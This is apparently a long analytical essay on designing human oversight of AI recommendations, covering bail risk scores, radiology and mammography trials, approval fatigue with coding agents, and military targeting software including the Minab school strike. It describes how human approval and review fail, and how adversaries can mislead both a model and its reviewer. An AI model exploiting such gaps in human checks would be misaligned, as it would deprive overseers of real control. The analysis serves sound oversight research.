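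The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had not been doing, and this makes the recommendation's own effect harder to isolate. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, she concludes that the recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although their judges are unlikely to have learned anything new from a low rating.

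The study separates the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, which few other studies do. It cannot show why the recommendation affected judges' decisions. The results fit the explanation that it protected judges from blame, but judges may also have deferred to the legislature, or learned from the law that the state considered a "moderate" risk acceptable.

The study also does not show that people spent less time in jail. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms using risk assessments in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges differed enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The study's findings and the brief's could both be true, because some defendants pay the required deposit and go home.

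*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of elected judges, tests more directly how the personal risk of ignoring a recommendation affects decisions. It reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The advice presumably did not become more informative for those few weeks, so the likely cause is that judges had more to lose from a visible mistake. But an election may make any release riskier for a judge, whether or not an algorithm advised against it. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, which suggests that the extra detention did little for public safety.

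### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Albright had to assume that nothing else changed for only one of the two groups of defendants. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this assumption by randomising whether the judge saw the advice (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case but gave the judge the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released arrestees on a signature, with no cash bail, 74.4% of the time with the assessment and 74.8% without it.

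*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated data and found that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. The study also examined whether the decisions improved, which is hard to measure because cash bail is a mistake if the arrestee would have behaved well without it, and nobody can observe how those who had to pay would have behaved otherwise.

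Randomisation gets around the problem. Apart from chance, the share of arrestees who would behave well if released on a signature is the same in both groups, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other. For each group, one needs only

(released on a signature and misbehaved) − (released on a signature and behaved),

with both counts divided by all the cases in the group. The difference between the two groups' results equals the difference between their error rates, if both kinds of mistake count equally. For missed court dates in Imai's data, the results are −27.7% with the assessment and −28.5% without it. The error rate was therefore about 0.8 points higher with the assessment, a difference well within chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement.

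The algorithm never decided alone in the trial, but the data can be used to estimate a range for how well it would have done. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, following every recommendation would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made with or without the assessment, mostly because cash bail would have been imposed unnecessarily.

The trial measures the average effect of scores and recommendations together, so unlike the Kentucky study, it cannot separate the two. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the original analysis covers only one judge, and that when a judge who sees the assessment agrees with it, the data cannot show what the judge would have decided without it. The judge may also have learned from the even-numbered cases how to weigh risk factors in the odd-numbered ones, which would hide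 some of the effect.

Advice may have changed judges' decisions so much in Kentucky and so little in Dane County because the consequences of ignoring it differed. Leniency exposes judges to blame, and Kentucky's legislature gave them cover for it. In Dane County, when the judge and the recommendation disagreed, the recommendation was usually harsher, and the judge was free to ignore it. Two places are too few to test this explanation.

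### Whether overrides improve decisions

A penalty for ignoring recommendations matters less if most of the departures it discourages are mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who could override an algorithm. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' cases to see how some defendants behave when released, even though a stricter judge would have detained them. They still have to extrapolate to defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

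Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge did better than the algorithm. One possible reason is that an algorithm can rank defendants well and still have a bad threshold. Angelova and colleagues compare judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so a badly chosen threshold does not affect the comparison. The Dane County analysis evaluated the algorithm's actual recommendations, which were too strict. The courts, algorithms and judges also differed. Neither study shows that judges in general are better or worse than algorithms.

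### When pressure to comply helps

If most overrides are no better than random, discouraging them more strongly could improve decisions. Other evidence also counts against leaving people free to choose. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In slides on an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. Stronger pressure to comply might have narrowed that gap.

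McLaughlin and Spiess accept that an extra loss for wrongly ignoring a recommendation can help when the person and the designer disagree about how bad the mistakes are. Suppose an operator counts a missed overload as a loss of 9, while the company counts it as 19. The operator's threshold is 10%, and the company's is 5%. An extra loss of 10 lowers the operator's threshold to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. But it also lowers the threshold of a colleague who already shares the company's view from 5% to 3.3%, and that colleague will switch too often.

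Pressure to follow a recommendation also carries its flaws into the decision. In Dane County, full compliance would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, and in the crisis-hotline experiment, a biased model's instructions produced bias that unaided participants had not shown. Partial compliance may also affect groups unequally. Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky, although its formula does not use gender.

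Ideally, an organisation would discourage overrides only by people whose overrides make things worse. Identifying those people is hard for courts and slow even for a grid company with a simulator, because an operator who overrides the software twice a month will take years to make enough overrides to judge.

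## Who judges first and which cases reach a person

An organisation that cannot tell whose overrides improve decisions can still change the workflow without a better model. It can choose whether operators see the software's answer before or after forming a view, which cases they see, and what happens if they do nothing. The table lists six common arrangements, which organisations often combine.

| Arrangement | What the person receives | Steps | Output | Main cost | Where it fails |
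|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | The case and the AI's answer together | The person reads both and decides | The person's decision | Little extra work | The AI's error shapes the person's first impression |
| Human first | The case, then the AI's answer | The person answers, sees the AI's answer, then keeps or revises their own | The person's decision | Effort of judging twice | The person never revises, or skips the first answer |
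| Tie-breaker | The case alone | A person and the AI answer separately; a second person settles disagreements | The majority answer | A second person for some cases | The person and the AI make the same mistake |
| Deferral | Only the cases the system passes on | The system settles confident cases; a person settles the rest | A decision by either | Checking cases that nobody saw | The system is confident and wrong |
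| Approval | A proposed action | The system acts only if the person agrees | An approved action | Delay, and attention to every action | The person approves without checking |
| Veto | A proposed action and a deadline | The system acts unless the person objects | An action nobody stopped | Constant watchfulness | Nobody is looking |

### Before or after the person's own answer

People who see an AI's answer first may anchor on it, so one possible remedy is to ask for their own answer beforehand. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start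 reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, equivalent to about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They avoided some of the AI's errors this way but also missed some of its help, and the AI was more accurate than they were. Overall accuracy was 91% in the group that saw the AI's answer first and 90% in the group that answered first. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, even though answering first added a step.

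*From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), also found little overall difference between doctors who consulted a language model from the start and those who answered first. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases based on real patients. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when they consulted it from the start. The difference between the last two scores was not significant, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps.

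The AI may also have anchored on the doctors' answers. The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. It was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should give the AI only the case.

### Making people think first

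Asking for a provisional answer, like using a checklist or a compulsory pause, is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

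| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps undid slightly less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions, but they did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, participants' accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The steps seem to have made people less willing to follow the AI in general, without making them much better at telling when to follow it.

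Users may not welcome such steps, since participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who most liked and trusted their system tended to do worse when it was wrong. An organisation that chooses a workflow by surveying its users could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to notice.

People may also skip a step they find tedious. In Everett's trial, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, even with a facilitator available throughout. An operator on a night shift could type any number as a provisional estimate just to unlock the forecast. The log would then show an independent judgement that the operator never made.

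### Independent judgement with a tie-breaker

An organisation can avoid anchoring by never showing people the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies one such arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also doesn't see the AI's answer, decides the case.

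The tree was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets tested, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The datasets contained over 41,000 human decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal rearrest. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% of cases for the easiest dataset and 49% for the hardest, so part of the gain came from using more human labour.

To see how the tree works, let p_H be the accuracy of each person and p_AI that of the AI. If their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

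p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the first person is right and the AI is wrong, and in the third it is the other way round. In both of these, the tie-breaker has to be right. With people who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the result is

0.6375 + 0.0844 + 0.1594 = 0.88.

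The tie-breaker is needed in 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.85, or 32.5%, of cases. The tree is right 88% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. In experiments, people who get AI advice usually don't beat the AI alone. The tree also beats a majority vote of three people (84%). In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that the tree needed 28–44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote on six datasets.

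Independence is a strong assumption, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. In the ten datasets, tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong. If the tie-breaker in the example has those two accuracy rates instead of 75%, the tree's accuracy falls to 84%, slightly below that of the AI alone.

People who received AI advice had the opposite problem. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but kept their own answer 80% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong. The tree was therefore about 10 points more accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was right, and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

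Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers people had already given, rather than having people work through a tree. In a real tree, the tie-breaker would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed, and might take more care.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in a hospital study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score exceeded a preset level, the mammogram went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as a third reader gave better results than conventional reading. A meeting takes more time than a third vote, but it lets people compare their reasons.

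### Errors that an adversary can cause

If the gains and losses stayed the same, the tree would beat AI advice whenever the AI was right in more than about 53% of cases (11.9 / (10.4 + 11.9)). An AI with an average accuracy of 77% is well above that threshold. But an adversary can choose which cases the AI sees. A fraudster who learns what kind of transaction a bank's model approves will send only that kind, and the model may be wrong about nearly all of them.

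When the AI is wrong, the tree gives the right answer only if both people are right. If each person is right 75% of the time, both are right in 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, of these cases, so the bank would do better with one unaided employee. The AI's average accuracy in testing does not reveal this problem, because the test cases did not come from someone trying to defeat the AI.

The danger is greater when the same deception misleads both the model and the person. Suppose an attacker falsifies the meter readings that both the grid model and the operator rely on. The model will probably classify the line as safe, the operator will probably judge it safe too, and under the tree their shared answer will stand without a tie-breaker. Even a tie-breaker would be little help without other evidence, such as a report from a crew at the substation.

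### Passing only some cases to a person

In the arrangements so far, a person judges every case. Deferral saves that effort on cases the system can settle confidently. The rule follows from the costs behind the threshold. In the control-room example, needless switching costs 1 and a missed overload costs 19. If p is the chance of an overload, the software's expected loss is 19p if it leaves the line alone and 1 − p if it switches. Suppose that having the operator review a case costs 0.3, counting both the operator's time and the mistakes they will still make. The software should pass the case to the operator when

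min(19p, 1 − p) > 0.3,

which is true when p is between about 1.6% and 70%. It would leave a line with a 1% chance of overloading alone, switch for one with an 80% chance, and send the 8% forecast to the operator.

This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose that on hot, windless days, lines the model gives a 1% chance of overloading actually overload 4% of the time. The expected loss from leaving them alone is then 0.76, more than twice the cost of a review, but the operator never sees these cases. A model that overestimates the risk does less damage, since it only sends the operator more cases than necessary.

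Grid operators will notice an overload that the software missed. Where mistakes take years to appear, as in cancer screening, or never appear at all, the organisation has to have people check a random sample of the cases the system was confident about. It also needs to measure how often reviewers are wrong on the deferred cases, because people may make more mistakes on them than on average cases.

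### Should the person also see the AI's estimate?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt the value of attaching the AI's probability to each case it passes to a person. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

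The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and hurt it when the AI was uncertain. A deferral rule sends the uncertain cases to a person.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, but that alone could not explain why uncertain predictions made them worse. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they also counted the same evidence twice. Suppose a condition has a 50% chance of being present, and a hazy patch on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 60%. The AI also predicts 60%, because of the same patch. A second, independent signal of that strength would justify raising the estimate to 69%, but the AI's prediction adds no new evidence, so the estimate should stay at 60%.

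The researchers then used the results to calculate how best to divide cases for one condition, cloudy areas in the lung. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If the cost was high enough, people should be involved in about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see the prediction much more often, so training them to do this might change the best division. Nobody has tested this division in a hospital, and radiologists might read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were hard for the AI.

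### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the country's screening programme. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist also read those scored 10.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. The detection rates in the table come from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

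| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The trial aimed to show that AI support would not raise their rate by more than 20%. It succeeded, because the confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. This is strong evidence that the programme could reduce its radiologists' workload without missing many more cancers.

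It is less clear how much patients gained from the higher sensitivity. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2, which could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

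A hospital that copies this arrangement has to keep checking the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the same kind of software. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%, so an update can change which women get a second reader even if the rule stays the same. Both versions gave a 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so most of those cancers would have had a single reader.

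Some researchers would go further and let low-risk images skip radiologists entirely. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a study in which this strategy reduced the reading of standard digital mammograms by 62% but increased the share of women called back for more tests. The research team wants more research on safety and legal responsibility, since the AI alone would clear some women.

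### Approval and veto

Deferral determines which cases reach a person, but the organisation must also decide what happens if that person does not respond. Consider again the software that gives the operator two minutes to respond to a plan for splitting a busbar. Under an approval rule, the software splits the busbar only if the operator agrees, so an operator who is busy elsewhere will miss necessary switching. Under a veto rule, it splits the busbar unless the operator objects, so the same operator will allow unnecessary switching.

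If nobody checks the software's recommendations to re-route, it is better for every one of them to take effect unless a person vetoes it, because the company set the threshold so that the software recommends switching only when switching is cheaper on average.

The argument for approval therefore has to rest on something the threshold leaves out. The probabilities may be badly calibrated, or the action may harm people whose losses the company did not count. The action may also be irreversible, whereas someone who waits can often still act later. This last reason applies to an amputation but not to splitting a busbar, which operators can usually reverse.

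A veto gives people control only if they have time to use it. If a switching plan runs unless an operator vetoes it within two minutes, but the operator needs five minutes to understand it, the system is almost fully automatic.

### When approval becomes routine

Each approval request takes some of a person's attention, which can make requiring consent for every action less safe than it looks. An operator who needs three minutes to check a request can handle ten an hour and have half the hour left for other work. Forty requests would take two hours to check properly, so an operator who receives that many every hour can only keep up by checking less carefully.

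In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a large hospital system as they read more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. During the study, the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

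The radiologists may have stopped checking carefully, or they may have learned that the AI was usually right. The rejection rate alone is not enough to tell which. But some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients differed just as much, some of these radiologists were relying on the AI too much or too little.

AI agents that write software provide more direct evidence, because testers can insert dangerous actions and count how many of them people stop. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default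 in Claude Code*. In August 2026, the company made automated checking the default for most of its subscription plans.

Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. The developer blog Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and Anthropic's automated classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue made them worse, but even at the start they missed about five dangerous commands in six.

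Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents get more done when they don't wait for permission. A full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands that people and the classifier blocked, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Even so, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, and it is evidence against relying on a person to approve every small step.

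People may review work better when they approve it in larger units. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they evidently read it. A grid operator could likewise review one switching plan for the afternoon more carefully than forty separate switch movements. The software would then need to stop and ask again if changed conditions forced it to depart from the plan.

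## How armed forces divide the work in targeting and planning

Armed forces approve many attacks from a list, much as a grid operator might approve one switching plan for a whole afternoon. Before a commander sees the list, many people and several kinds of software have worked on it, and some of the judgements behind it may be years old. The commander owns the decision, but how much is left to decide depends on the earlier steps.

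### From detection to strike

In deliberate targeting, staff prepare targets weeks or months ahead. In dynamic targeting, they respond to something that has just appeared, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Both follow roughly the same steps.

| Step | What software can contribute | Kind of output | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks a possible vehicle in drone video | Prediction | Image analyst |
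| Identification | Combines intelligence on what an object is and who uses it | Prediction | Targeting analyst |
| Nomination | Ranks possible targets and proposes some for attack | Recommendation | Targeting staff |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles | Recommendation | Targeting staff |
| Legal and collateral-damage review | Estimates the blast area and the civilians inside it | Prediction | Legal adviser, commander |
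| Approval | Records the choice | Decision, made by the commander | Aircrew or missile unit |
| Strike | Guides the weapon to the approved point | The decision takes effect | – |
| Assessment | Compares images from before and after | Prediction | Analysts, commander |

Most of these outputs are predictions, and nearly all concern the present. "This building is a barracks" is a prediction even if an analyst typed it into a database ten years ago, and people working on later steps treat it as fact. A legal adviser who weighs expected civilian deaths against the military value of a barracks has to assume that the building is a barracks, so even a careful legal review can miss a mistaken identification.

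*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that at the review stage in British doctrine, a legal adviser asks whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser also asks whether it should. No fixed rule answers the second question. A lawful strike may, for example, lose the attacker the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. Software can estimate a blast area, but a person has to judge how much that cooperation is worth.

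### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented targeting software is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. A user can then select the target and compare aircraft and weapons, which the software ranks by criteria such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

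Staff used to do this work in eight or nine separate systems and copied detections from one to the next by hand. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimates that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Joining the systems removed a lot of tedious work. It may also have removed some accidental checks, since a person who copies a detection into another system might notice that it looks wrong.

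Maven also contains a large language model, which until now has been Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary language, have it look for patterns across thousands of detections, and use it to develop possible plans. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. The number of people using Maven rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000 in September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

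In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an exercise is easier than a war, and the comparison measures speed rather than accuracy. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates.

Some older Pentagon data, cited by Air Force Times, are less favourable. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. The data became public in 2024, and image recognition has improved since then. They also cover only the first steps in the table, and recognising a lorry may not reveal who is driving it.

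Palantir's UK head insists that a human always makes the final decision and calls this "the current set-up", MyJoyOnline reports. That human's share of the work can be small. Rozouvan writes in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the platform can run automatically, so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, soldiers approved targets on a phone or tablet. Having the system act once a human approves is the fifth of the ten levels of automation.

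### Gospel and Lavender

Maven's users mostly look for objects. In Gaza, Israel reportedly used an AI system called Lavender for a harder task, estimating whether individual people were militants. Much of the public evidence about Israel's use of AI there comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers for the magazines +972 and Local Call. His April 2024 article on Lavender drew on six officers who had served in the war. An earlier article, from November 2023, described Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack. The Israeli military disputes much of this account.

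| | The officers' account, as Abraham reports it | The Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel | It proposes buildings far faster than people could, and a former officer compared the result to a factory | It gives analysts recommendations, which they compare with their own identification |
| Lavender | It scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point marked 37,000 | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence; the military uses no AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist |
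| Checking a name | One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man | Analysts must verify every target independently |
| Civilian deaths | In the first weeks, commanders accepted 15 or 20 for one junior militant | Procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and expected harm for each target |

The military and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but both accounts could be true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did. Neither side has published the records that would settle the disagreement.

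The officers also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then authorised wide use of the list. If 90% of all the marked people were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. (The 90% is a share of the people the system flagged, so it does not need the base-rate correction that the insulator example needed.) A 20-second check of a person's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but miss a policeman or a man who shared a militant's name.

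Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an essay by a scholar and former US naval intelligence officer, describes Lavender and Gospel as decision-support systems in which people ultimately decide. This correctly describes who has formal authority. But if the officers' account is accurate, the person approving a name had learned almost nothing about it except that the system had selected it. The process would then be in effect automated under the test that the EU's data protection supervisor applies to police and employers.

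### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was previously possible. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who said that Maven identified the highest-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000.

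A simple calculation gives a sense of the pace. If reviewers work around the clock, the time they have for each target is

(number of teams × 24 hours) / number of targets.

| Teams working in parallel | Time per target, for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes |
| 83 | 2 hours |

These figures are only illustrative, because the military has not disclosed how many teams reviewed the targets, and staff probably prepared many of them before the first day. If 20 teams had also worked through the three days before the attack, each target would have had nearly two hours. To keep the old standard of review, a force that attacks ten times as many targets in a day needs ten times as many reviewers or ten times as much notice, unless software does part of the reviewing.

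Work on proposed target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes with Maven, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some of the saved hours may have been clerical work, which could be cut without harm. But Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to check that they are aiming at legitimate military targets.

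### The school at Minab

One of the sites attacked on the first day was a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had killed 157 people there, including 123 children, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that satellite images had for years shown a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances that cut the school off from the base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The Decoder's *The US military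 used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The identification was therefore wrong long before the war, and a person could have corrected it. Bloomberg's sources, who took part in the Pentagon's internal review, say that Maven then recommended attacking the site on the first day. They also say that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had ended its civilian-harm programme in 2025. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026).

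Early accounts gave AI a smaller role than Bloomberg's did in September. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The accounts don't really conflict, because in Bloomberg's, people left the record out of date, the software presented it as a recommendation, and other people accepted it.

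The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, is stronger than this evidence supports, but the article relays some useful details from Bloomberg. Some staff had expected Maven to warn them about outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This resembles the errors of omission in the automation-bias experiments. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target.

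The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, although investigators had submitted a report to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. The public therefore does not know who approved the target, how long the review took, or whether anyone looked at a recent image. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, and no outlet has reported that the software ordered the strike. But knowing who gave the order would not necessarily show how much the software influenced the strike.

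Settling that would require knowing what would have happened without Maven. Staff working by hand would have started from the same database and might well have listed the school too. But with hours to spend on the site, they might also have looked at a photograph and seen the playground. The available evidence supports the view that fast, trusted software made an old mistake harder to catch, but it does not establish that a slower process would have caught it.

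The case also shows why a second review often catches fewer errors than it seems to. If a reviewer checks Maven's recommendation against the database that produced it, the two will match even if the database is wrong. An independent check needs a different source, such as a new image or a public map. The grid operator has the same problem when false meter readings reach both the operator and the model.

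Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to secure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments on automation bias and routine approval suggest the same. Officers have more training and far more at stake than most participants in those experiments, but they may also have less time, and an officer who removes a real missile base from the target list will have to explain why.

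### The case for faster targeting

Armed forces adopted these tools because people could not keep up with the data. In 2022, the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the company's images from a single day. Without software, most of those images go unseen, including ones that show civilian sites such as playgrounds. Speed also matters when a launcher is about to fire or will be gone in ten minutes.

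Slow, human targeting is not especially safe either. In 1988, the overwhelmed crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which had no AI on board, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In 2021, a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after staff misidentified them. Lawfare argues that the problem at Minab is how the Defense Department works, and that AI's role in the process is a distraction.

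Software could catch some of these mistakes. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want records automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. The software could check thousands of records, and people would have to examine only the mismatches. Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

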